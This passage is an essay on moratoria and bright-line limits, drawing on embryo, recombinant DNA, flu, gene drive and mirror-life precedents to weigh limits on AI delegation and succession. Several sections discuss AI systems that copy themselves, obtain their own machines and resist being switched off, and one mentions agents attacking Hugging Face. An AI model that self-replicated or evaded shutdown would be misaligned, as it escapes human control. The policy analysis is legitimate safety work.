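A common answer to worries about a gradual slide is that if we can stop now, we can stop later. Volokh replies that the "we" who decide later will be different. But his examples show only that slides can happen, not that they usually do, and he accepts that a first step sometimes makes the next less likely. He also notes that fear of a bad second step can lead people to reject a good first one. A constitutional barrier against the second step can make the first acceptable.

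### Fourteen days

Four decades of British law on embryo research provide a test of these ideas. In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born, the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its 1984 report, the committee found no single stage of development at which keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory suddenly became wrong. But it concluded that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety", and recommended a limit of 14 days after fertilisation.

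The committee chose 14 days for a biological reason. At about 15 days the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Until around then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. There were reasons for other limits too. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. Parliament adopted the committee's number in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which forbids the licensing authority to let anyone keep an embryo after the streak has appeared and treats it as having appeared by the end of 14 days. Researchers can therefore count days instead of arguing about what they see under a microscope.

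The limit probably made research easier to permit, as Volokh's argument would predict. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, though the bill later ran out of time. In April 1990 it voted 364 to 193 to allow research under licence. Scientists had campaigned hard in between, so the limit wasn't the only cause, but it let members vote for embryo research without also allowing research on fetuses.

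Other parts of the law changed while the 14-day limit stayed the same. The 1990 Act allowed research for five purposes, mostly related to infertility and inherited disease. Parliament added three more in 2001, which opened the way to stem cell research, and in 2008 it permitted some embryos that combined human and animal material. A list of purposes has no obvious stopping point, since each new purpose resembles one already on it.

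For most of this time the limit did not constrain researchers, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for much more than a week. In May 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopping because of the rule. In *Nature* that same week, three specialists in ethics and policy called for a review of the limit. In 2019 Chinese teams kept monkey embryos alive for about 20 days, which suggested that human embryos could also develop beyond 14 days.

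Pressure to move the limit then grew quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped listing research on embryos grown beyond 14 days as prohibited and asked countries to hold public discussions about it. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator did the same in November 2024, although only Parliament can change the law. Supporters argue that many miscarriages and birth defects originate between the second and fourth weeks, a period scientists can hardly study. After 28 days, researchers can use tissue that women donate after abortions.

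That is a better reason for choosing 28 days than there was for choosing 14 in 1984. But if Parliament moved the limit because the next two weeks were scientifically valuable, the new limit would be harder to defend when someone made the same case for the following two. Warnock later argued for keeping the limit at 14 days because she thought only a fixed rule could stop a slippery slope.

A bright-line rule can also cover too little. Since about 2021, researchers have built models of embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and by 2023 some resembled a human embryo at 14 days. The law counts the days from when somebody begins to create an embryo, and it is doubtful whether the models are legally embryos, so the 14-day limit may not apply to them at all.

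The history of the 14-day limit on embryo research is good evidence that an arbitrary line can gain acceptance if lawmakers draw it early. In 1990 no laboratory's income depended on research past the fourteenth day, so nobody had much reason to lobby against the limit. This history is much weaker evidence that such a line can withstand strong demand, because the limit faced none for its first quarter-century. The limit was also easy to enforce because embryo research takes place in a small number of licensed laboratories, while a limit on economic delegation to AI would have to bind millions of firms.

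### Which slides have a place to stop?

The steps toward AI succession differ greatly in whether they offer a conspicuous place to stop:

| Slide | Conspicuous place to stop | How people could slip past it |
|---|---|---|
| Political authority | no AI system votes or holds office | AI makes every decision and a person signs it |
| Self-copying probes | no launches | a probe learns to copy itself from instructions sent later |
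| Releasing model weights | each release is a definite act, but "too capable" is a matter of degree | each model is only slightly better than the last |
| Economic delegation | none, because firms have long since left zero behind | not applicable |
| Skills and infrastructure | the last qualified teacher, which is too late | newcomers fill the posts without learning the work |
| Values | none | not applicable |

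A total ban on AI votes or self-copying probes sets a clear limit, as "no gas" did in Schelling's account of limits in war. A law that gave AI systems 1 percent of the votes would offer no similarly clear reason to refuse 2 percent. For economic delegation, a limit of half of all decisions would be a round number, but officials would have to define a single decision, and a company could combine a thousand small ones into a large one that a manager approved. A better rule would protect people's ability to take back control by requiring a trained human team to run the system for one week every year. An inspector could check this without measuring how much AI does for the rest of the year.

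A legislature could ban some means of changing people's values, such as AI systems that conceal that they are trying to persuade someone. It couldn't draw a bright line limiting how far those values change, because values have no zero point or unit of measurement.

### A line, a series of reviews or a limit on speed

A single line fails if lawmakers put it in the wrong place, and they would have to draw it without knowing where the point of no return lies. It also does nothing to stop the slide before the line, and firms may treat everything short of it as approved. If many firms stop just before the line, they will have a shared interest in moving it.

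Review points avoid the need to choose in advance where to draw a single line. They resemble Carlson's widely spaced settings, because at each review people compare the present with the start, and the gap is large enough to notice. But supporters of an irreversible step can ask again after each refusal, and a single approval is permanent. If reviewers have a 10 percent chance of mistakenly approving a step each time they consider it, yearly requests give it a 65 percent chance of approval within ten years. Allowing only one request in those ten years would keep the chance at 10 percent. Reviewers who grew up with AI-run ministries might also judge by the world they know and have trouble imagining the starting point, so the law should specify it and require tests of whether people can still do the work.

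A speed limit gives people time to notice trouble and to learn, but it may not stop a slide. Quinn's man may advance by only one setting a week, and he still reaches the last one after about 19 years. Suppose a country lets AI take over no more than 2 percent of its administrative work each year, and could retrain enough people to take back 5 percent a year. After 12 and a half years AI does 25 percent of the work, and taking it back would need five years. If the law caps restoration time at five years, every further step breaks that cap while obeying the speed limit. Slow change may also attract less opposition, for the reasons Volokh gives.

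These devices can offset one another's weaknesses if legislators match them to the kind of slide they face. A flat ban suits votes for AI systems and self-copying probes, where a limit of zero is still possible and few people would yet lose anything from a ban, just as few researchers did when Parliament adopted the 14-day limit. Economic delegation is already under way, so it needs a ceiling on restoration time, regular tests against that ceiling, and a limit on the speed of delegation low enough that firms can't exceed the ceiling between tests. If a ministry fails a test, the law should require it to stop delegating at once, without waiting for reviewers to agree that the last small step was the one that went too far.

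## What did earlier moratoria on heritable and self-spreading technologies achieve?

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is unusual because it is a criminal law. Since 1974, biologists and diplomats have tried to hold back several other heritable or self-spreading technologies, but mostly they could only ask people to stop.

### Two pauses that scientists ended themselves

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first was building new plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange, that could give bacteria new abilities to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The second was joining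 DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Researchers who wanted to put other animal DNA into plasmids were asked to weigh their plans carefully, but not to defer them. The signers said they were judging potential risks because there was little data on actual ones.

Nobody could punish a researcher who ignored the letter. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. It also gave a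 shorter list of experiments that should still be deferred, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of American projects and could withhold the money, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. For riskier work, the guidelines required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so 10,000 might still survive a spill, which helps explain why researchers also limited volumes. Within a few years, scientists concluded that the dangers were minimal.

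Influenza researchers announced a similar pause in January 2012, to last 60 days. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had caused an outcry by making versions of H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, that could pass through the air between ferrets. The pause covered any work on highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals, according to *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). Other H5N1 research could continue.

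The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted a year. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013) reports that 40 of the researchers declared it over in January 2013 because some countries had finished reviewing their rules and others nearly had. The United States had not finished, so Kawaoka had to keep waiting for the NIH, while Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that had other funders. The countries that had decided disagreed about containment. Canada required its highest level. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) notes that Dutch advisers thought a level below that was adequate.

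Critics disagreed about whether the pause had been too long or too short. Virology Blog's *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013) called the moratorium ill-conceived. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called ending it "premature and irresponsible", because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, and scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that such an assessment was still missing. In 1974 Berg's group had asked the NIH to set up an experimental programme on the hazards, and by 1975 researchers were building safer bacteria. The flu researchers, by contrast, spent their year mainly explaining their work and waiting for officials, which was a poor use of a pause if its purpose was to learn something.

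The flu pause also did not stop publication, the least reversible step, since researchers could destroy their stored viruses but could not recall a published paper. In December 2011 an American advisory board had urged the journals to leave out key details of the two studies, but it changed its mind the following March. *Nature* published one study in full in May 2012 and *Science* published the other in June, while the pause was still running.

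In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for projects that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The government could enforce the pause only against researchers who wanted its funding. The pause interrupted about twenty projects, and the NIH later allowed roughly half of them to continue. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such projects before funding them.

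### Sterile seeds and gene drives

In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company patented a way of engineering plants to produce seeds that would not germinate, so farmers would have had to buy new seed every year. Opponents called it Terminator technology. In 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, recommended that governments not approve such seeds for field tests until there was enough scientific data to justify the tests, or for sale until after strictly controlled assessments of the effects on ecology, food security and farmers. The recommendation, reproduced in the Convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, did not restrict laboratory work or patents.

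Only national regulators could enforce the 2000 moratorium on sterile seeds under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Campaigners at the time thought it much too weak, and ETC Group (2000) blamed a minority of delegates from rich countries. But the parties upheld it in 2006, India and Brazil wrote bans into national law, and no company has sold such seeds. The treaty can't be the only reason they were never sold, because the United States, where the technology came from, has never joined it. Monsanto, then the most prominent company in the field, had already promised in 1999 not to market sterile seeds after protests from farmers and charities.

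This moratorium is an odd precedent, because sterile plants spread less than fertile ones. According to the World Rainforest Movement's *UN Convention on Biological Diversity*, industry argued at the 2006 meeting that it needed the technology for genetically engineered trees, and the 2000 decision mentions limiting gene flow as a possible benefit. The parties were worried mostly about what sterile seeds would do to farmers and biodiversity, but the moratorium also held back a technology that might have made other releases easier to reverse.

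A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. In the ideal case, if 1 percent of a mosquito population carries the drive on both chromosomes and the insects mate at random, 72 percent carry it after seven generations and more than 99 percent after nine, which can take less than a year. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or the rats and mice that kill birds on islands.

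In 2018, campaigners asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on releasing gene drive organisms. The parties instead called for a precautionary approach, which some campaigners still welcomed (IP-Watch, 2018). Under the decision, governments should allow each release only after assessing its particular risks. Laboratory research could continue. In 2024 the parties added voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives.

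In October 2025, the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, rejected a motion asking members to hold off on releasing modified wild organisms that can replicate and spread in nature, including those carrying gene drives. *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) lost by one vote, according to GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetic engineering. Members instead adopted a policy that leaves room for such tools in conservation, with 88 percent in favour according to Revive & Restore, which develops them. Neither text was binding on governments.

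Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild. National governments have power over such releases because researchers need permission to release insects. In August 2025 Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives, although the mosquitoes the group had released there did not carry one.

### Edited children

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later, at the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and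 China changed its law. He Jiankui has since returned to gene editing research, without government support (Foong 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

In March 2019 specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on editing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos "to make genetically modified children", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Researchers could still have edited embryos that they did not implant, and doctors could still have edited patients' cells where the changes would not be inherited. The signers wanted governments to refuse permission only until they had met certain conditions. The head of the NIH backed the call, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes a field divided over it, and no treaty followed.

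Three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies renewed the call for a moratorium on editing the human germline in May 2025, this time for a fixed term of ten years. ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of evidence that the technique is safe, the absence of a global ethical consensus, and how few people would need it given how fast other therapies were improving. The call has no legal force, though BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* says it is meant to guide national legislatures. Many countries already have bans of varying strength. In the United States, for example, a clause in the annual budget law stops the drug regulator from considering applications to use the technique, but Congress has to renew it every year.

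Start-ups such as Preventive and Manhattan Genomics began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos. That November the same three organisations repeated their call, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) criticises commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. Research has so far provided little support for the companies' plans. In June 2026 researchers reported that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, had corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others.

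### Bacteria that nobody can make yet

Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and it is the same in every known organism. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (The Express Tribune, 2024) reported that 38 scientists warned in December 2024 against building a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance and then spread uncontrollably.

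Scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even in the most secure laboratory, and that funders not pay for such work. They did not recommend restricting research on mirror molecules. Some of them had worked toward mirror life and, according to the forum summary *Biological risk from the mirror world*, had assumed it would be harmless until they discussed it in more depth.

Support for the idea has grown since then. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But no government has adopted one, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who is disappointed that major scientific bodies haven't either. Britain's research funder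 has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said that they will not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias.

The warning also has doubters. AAI (2025), an immunologists' association newsletter, cites one who thought the scientists had said too little about how the immune system might respond and how many existing drugs might work.

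| Moratorium | Act to avoid | Still allowed | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | two types of experiment | all other recombinant work | nobody; later the NIH, through grants | full compliance; rules replaced it after Asilomar |
| Sterile seeds, 2000 | approving field tests or sale | laboratory work, patents | national regulators | no sales in 26 years |
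| H5N1, 2012 | making the virus more transmissible in mammals | other H5N1 work, publication | the signers; the NIH, for its grantees | 60 days became a year; the signers ended it |
| US funding pause, 2014 | paying to make three kinds of virus more dangerous | work with other money | federal agencies | three years; case-by-case review replaced it |
| Heritable editing, 2015 onward | pregnancies from edited embryos | embryo research, treating patients | national courts and regulators | He broke the norm in 2018; start-ups are now preparing |
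| Gene drives, 2018 | releases without a risk assessment | laboratory work | national governments | no known release; IUCN rejected a moratorium by one vote |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | creating them | mirror molecules | funders, so far | nobody is able to create them yet |

### Why did some of them hold?

In the simplest sense, a moratorium holds if nobody does the forbidden act while it is in force. Only the norm against edited children has failed that test, but some of the others were easy to keep. BBC Science Focus reports estimates that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so two years without it don't show whether the request not to create it works.

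Moratoria may succeed because violations are visible. Selling sterile seeds, for example, would be hard to hide from the farmers who planted them. But the experiments that Berg's group deferred would have taken place inside laboratories, where outsiders couldn't see them, and everyone still complied. He Jiankui's case suggests that such work becomes visible because scientists want credit. Most people learned about the twins only after their birth, and He told the summit about them himself because he wanted credit for being first. Academic scientists have little reason to do an experiment that they can't publish, but a clinic with paying clients could profit without publishing anything.

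A moratorium is more likely to be broken when more groups are able to break it. If ten groups could do something forbidden, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing it in any year, the chance that nobody does it for ten years is about 37 percent. With a thousand such groups, somebody almost certainly will within the first year. By 2012, two laboratories had made the airborne H5N1 viruses, and the NIH funded both. By 2018, many laboratories knew how to edit embryos, and He Jiankui needed only a fertility clinic and some willing couples. This pattern fits the record well, except that thousands of plant breeders could have adopted sterile seeds and none did.

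Weak demand is the better explanation for why companies never sold sterile seeds. They could already stop farmers from replanting by selling hybrids, whose offspring grow unevenly, or by making customers sign contracts. Sterile seeds offered them a small gain and a lot of bad publicity. Demand for recombinant DNA was also weak at first, since it had no practical application in 1975. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, opened in 1976, after the pause was over. New investment in embryo editing is therefore a worse sign for the ten-year moratorium than He Jiankui's experiment was.

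People can want a technology for reasons other than profit, though. The researchers who made airborne H5N1 wanted to resume the work as soon as they could, although nobody stood to make much money from it. Conservationists and malaria researchers want gene drives because they think the technology would save species and children's lives. That is probably why some of them voted against a moratorium that others considered a minimal precaution.

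A permitted substitute helps a moratorium hold mainly by reducing demand for the banned work. Researchers who gave up the two types of experiment in 1974 had plenty of other recombinant work to do, and soon had weakened bacteria that let them do more. The flu researchers had no other way to learn which mutations make H5N1 airborne, and their pause was one of the shortest. Couples who carry an inherited disease can usually have healthy children by testing embryos before implantation, so few of them need editing. But a substitute that serves patients doesn't always satisfy the person doing the work. The fathers He Jiankui recruited had HIV, and clinics already had a reliable way to wash sperm to protect the children from infection.

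Work on a permitted substitute can also make the forbidden act easier. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in cells, would make large mirror-image proteins much easier to produce, but a mirror bacterium would need one too. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists therefore draw the red line at the ribosome rather than the living cell. Stopping at the ribosome would be safer, but it would deprive chemists of a useful tool.

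Low demand and few capable actors together explain most of this record, and visibility adds the least to the explanation. But the causes can't be separated cleanly with only seven cases, because the moratoria that held longest tended to have several of these advantages at once.

### Why delegation is a different problem

Each of these moratoria covered a definite act, such as implanting an embryo or releasing a mosquito. A researcher in 1974 could say whether he had joined virus DNA to a plasmid. When a firm hands its bookkeeping to AI a little at a time, no single act marks the handover.

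A moratorium on delegating work to AI would also lack the other advantages of the 1974 one. Millions of firms would have to give up immediate savings, whereas the scientists of 1974 gave up only some experiments. Firms don't publish how they make decisions, and they have no funder like the NIH that pays for most of their work and can threaten to stop. They could still use AI to assist human staff, but that becomes delegation as the staff check less and less of its work.

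A moratorium on delegation can survive many breaches, as tax law does, but a moratorium on gene drive releases has to succeed every time because a single release could change a whole species. If 5 percent of firms illegally dismissed all their trained staff, the other 95 percent could still teach them how to do the work again. The moratorium can survive such breaches as long as the firms that obey it don't lose so much business to violators that they start breaking it too. The moratorium's drafters would learn more from the history of labour inspection or banking supervision than from Asilomar, because officials in those fields check large numbers of firms every year and expect to find violations.

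### Where the precedents fit better

Self-replicating AI systems have much more in common with gene drives and mirror bacteria. As with those, releasing one is a definite act that is hard to reverse because copies make more copies. There is also fairly little demand for releasing one. A company that wants a million copies of an AI system can run them on computers it controls, and gains little from a system that obtains its own machines and can't be switched off. So legislators could ban the release of self-sustaining systems and still let companies profit from copies they control.

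Biologists' containment methods also apply to AI. The weakened *E. coli* could barely survive outside the laboratory, much as an AI system with renewable permission would stop without new permits. Scientists at Asilomar also insisted that researchers rigorously test such safeguards before relying on them, and that precautions be strictest at the start. Experiments in which an AI system might copy itself could likewise begin under the highest containment, with restrictions relaxed only when evidence justified it.

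The easiest time to adopt a moratorium on self-replicating AI may have passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. Governments first tried to control nuclear weapons through the United Nations in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when several countries were already unwilling to give up the option of having them. Mirror bacteria don't exist, and nobody is known to be trying to make them. AI models have already copied themselves between machines in laboratory tests, so a moratorium on self-replicating AI would start closer to the position of nuclear weapons in 1946. Self-replicating interstellar probes are still in the same position as mirror bacteria.

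The mirror ribosome also has a counterpart in AI, the separate skills that replication requires. Companies want AI systems with these skills for security testing, sales and computer maintenance. Chemists could give up the mirror ribosome and lose only a tool that few people have ever used, but a moratorium on these skills would make software companies give up products that customers already pay for. It would therefore have to overcome strong demand, which a ban on release avoids.

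## Can the line be drawn before the consequences are known?

Earlier moratoria were easiest to keep when few people yet wanted the forbidden technology, which is also when people knew least about what it would do. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will cause. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." One of his examples was the car. In 1908 engineers could still have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Now people know about the pollution, but control is difficult because towns and jobs depend on cars.

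Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict the harm early, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply. He recommended keeping fixed costs low, building many small units rather than a few large ones, and keeping alternatives in use, even if this meant giving up economies of scale. A ministry that followed his advice might use several AI systems from different suppliers instead of one system for everything, and keep a human team able to do each system's work.

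The philosopher Marvin Croy argues in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that the advice to keep a technology correctable also depends on prediction. Correctability costs money, and people can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. Croy also argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, so counting options is no guide.

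Croy's objection is weaker for delegation to AI than for the car. A legislature that wants to be able to take back its tax office has to know how people run one, which the present staff can show it, and what it would cost to keep enough of them practised at the work. It doesn't have to foresee what AI will do to taxation. People can therefore often judge whether they could undo a step before they know whether they will want to, though they still need a forecast to decide how much that ability is worth. This argument doesn't work for a self-replicating system, because removing the copies depends on how they behave after release.

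Governments have managed new technologies better since 1980 than Collingridge expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that they have done well when the harm came by a familiar route, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. They have also done well with nuclear power and aviation, where a small number of competent operators can build in several layers of protection. They have done worse when the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or when its uses are diffuse and hard to define. Training the largest AI models resembles nuclear power in that it takes place in a few data centres. Replacing office staff with AI is much more diffuse. The article adds that regulators usually allow a technology into use and reduce its harms later, as they did with polluting cars, an approach that counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is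 reversible.

### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

Governments might agree that too much delegation to AI would be irreversible without knowing how much is too much. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of problem for climate change in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for the group at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

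When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, groups nearly always reached it. They did just as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Under these two conditions, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought fewer than 80 on average. The loss was then certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely for the other four, and all four suffered it. Most students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

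In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents it pays back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the extra chip is worth only 75 cents, so a selfish player won't buy it. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation will fail once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. The results, from 500 students, fit the prediction well:

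| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15 for the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | none |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | none |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | none |

The players in these experiments were students who played once for small sums, whereas governments can punish one another. But the point at which delegation becomes irreversible is far less certain than any threshold in the experiments, and nobody can state the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that studies disagree about whether groups do worse when they don't know the odds. Even if groups do no worse, a government that thinks its next step is unlikely to make delegation irreversible has little reason to hold back.

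### Putting the limit at the safe end

Environmental scientists have set limits without knowing exactly where the danger begins. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed "planetary boundaries" for processes such as climate change and ocean acidification. They estimated the range in which each dangerous threshold probably lies and put the boundary at the safe end of that range. For carbon dioxide, Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Table of the nine planetary boundaries* gives a range of 350 to 550 parts per million and a boundary of 350, which the atmosphere had already exceeded by 2009.

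The same method can set limits on losing a skill. In a craft whose members work for 40 years, ordinary training can no longer recover the skill once the last practitioner has too little time left before retirement to train a successor. If experts think that training a competent teacher takes five to ten years, the deadline falls 30 to 35 years after the last beginner entered, so the safe limit is 30 years.

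But Barrett and Dannenberg's students could have used this method too, and it didn't protect them. When the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, the safe choice was to buy 200. About a third of the students proposed that, but no group bought more than 120. A cautious limit tells people where to stop but doesn't penalize them for going a little past it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need penalties of their own, and cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Such penalties would help a moratorium on succession, because a government would know exactly what it would lose by crossing the limit, even though nobody knew where the danger began.

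### What the actual proposals would catch

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Requiring public support addresses the complaint that nobody has consented to succession. But the ban would prevent only the building of superintelligence, and therefore only the strongest forms of AI rule. A legislature could hand its courts and army to much weaker systems without violating the ban.

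The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt to the race toward superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to impose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low, as Rockström's group did. Developers used more than that to train some freely available models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

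A fixed limit on computation would soon stop limiting AI ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the limit would achieve in five years what now takes 243 times as much computation. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well, although they dislike doing so. Under their proposal, inspectors would also have to find existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

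The treaty would cover the development of more capable successors and make future self-replicating systems less dangerous. It deliberately allows people to keep using existing AI, so it would not cover most economic delegation, the loss of skills or the persuasion of millions of people by chatbots. Scher and colleagues say that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, or they will need much more intrusive controls on how people use AI. After agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it is harder to assume that governments still have time.

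The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples of what to prohibit include letting AI make nuclear launch decisions and building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human authorisation. These prohibitions would cover the release of self-replicating systems and part of a military handover, but not votes for AI systems or the gradual steps, which involve no single forbidden act.

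In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre draws the line at artificial general intelligence, which he describes as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems that lack at least one of these, which he calls Tool AI. Developers who combined all three would face strict liability and would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Governments would also cap the computation used to train and run AI. More limited systems would be exempt from strict liability.

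Aguirre's line would cover a system able to govern a country or survive by itself. It would not cover a firm that gave each job to a separate narrow system, because no single system would combine the three properties. Nor would it cover a minister who approved every recommendation from a brilliant AI adviser with no power to act. The exemption from liability might encourage both arrangements. Aguirre sees the danger in another chapter of the essay, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, where he describes an AI adviser whose advice is so reliably good that the person in charge only clicks "yes, go ahead". He also doubts that safety standards would stop companies from replacing their workers.

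All four proposals mainly restrict what AI systems can do, but economic delegation and the loss of skills become irreversible because people can no longer do the work themselves. A moratorium would need to cover both AI capabilities and the loss of human ones.

### Four questions for each step

For each candidate step, legislators can ask how long it would take to restore the earlier options, who could do it, whether those people would want to, and how confident anyone can be in the answers. The times below are rough estimates. Some are based on cases such as Klarna, Fogbank and the Conficker worm, and others on reasoning alone because nobody has taken those steps.

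| Step | Restoration time | Who could restore | Would they want to? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm automates a department | about a year | the firm | yes, if the AI does worse | high |
| Nearly all firms automate the same work | a decade or more | governments acting together | workers perhaps, owners probably not | low |
| An AI system wins office but officials and soldiers stay human | one term | voters | yes, if it governs badly | medium |
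| AI soldiers replace an army | perhaps never | nobody, unless the soldiers obey | opinions would differ | medium |
| AI systems get the vote | a few years, then perhaps never | human voters while they hold a majority | some would think repeal unjust | medium |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | never | nobody | the developer might | high |
| A self-replicating system spreads on other people's machines | weeks to many years | police and the machines' owners | mostly yes | low |
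| A government launches self-copying probes | never, once no craft can overtake them | the government, until then | unknown | high |
| A profession stops training beginners | 5 to 15 years | its remaining teachers | yes, if the AI does worse | medium |
| Its last teachers retire | 10 to 25 years, or never | researchers with good records | yes, if the AI does worse | low |
| A chatbot changes someone's opinion once | months, usually without help | that person | often no effort needed | medium |
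| A generation grows up with values shaped by AI | unknown | that generation | probably not | low |
| Humans die out | never | nobody | nobody left to want it | high |

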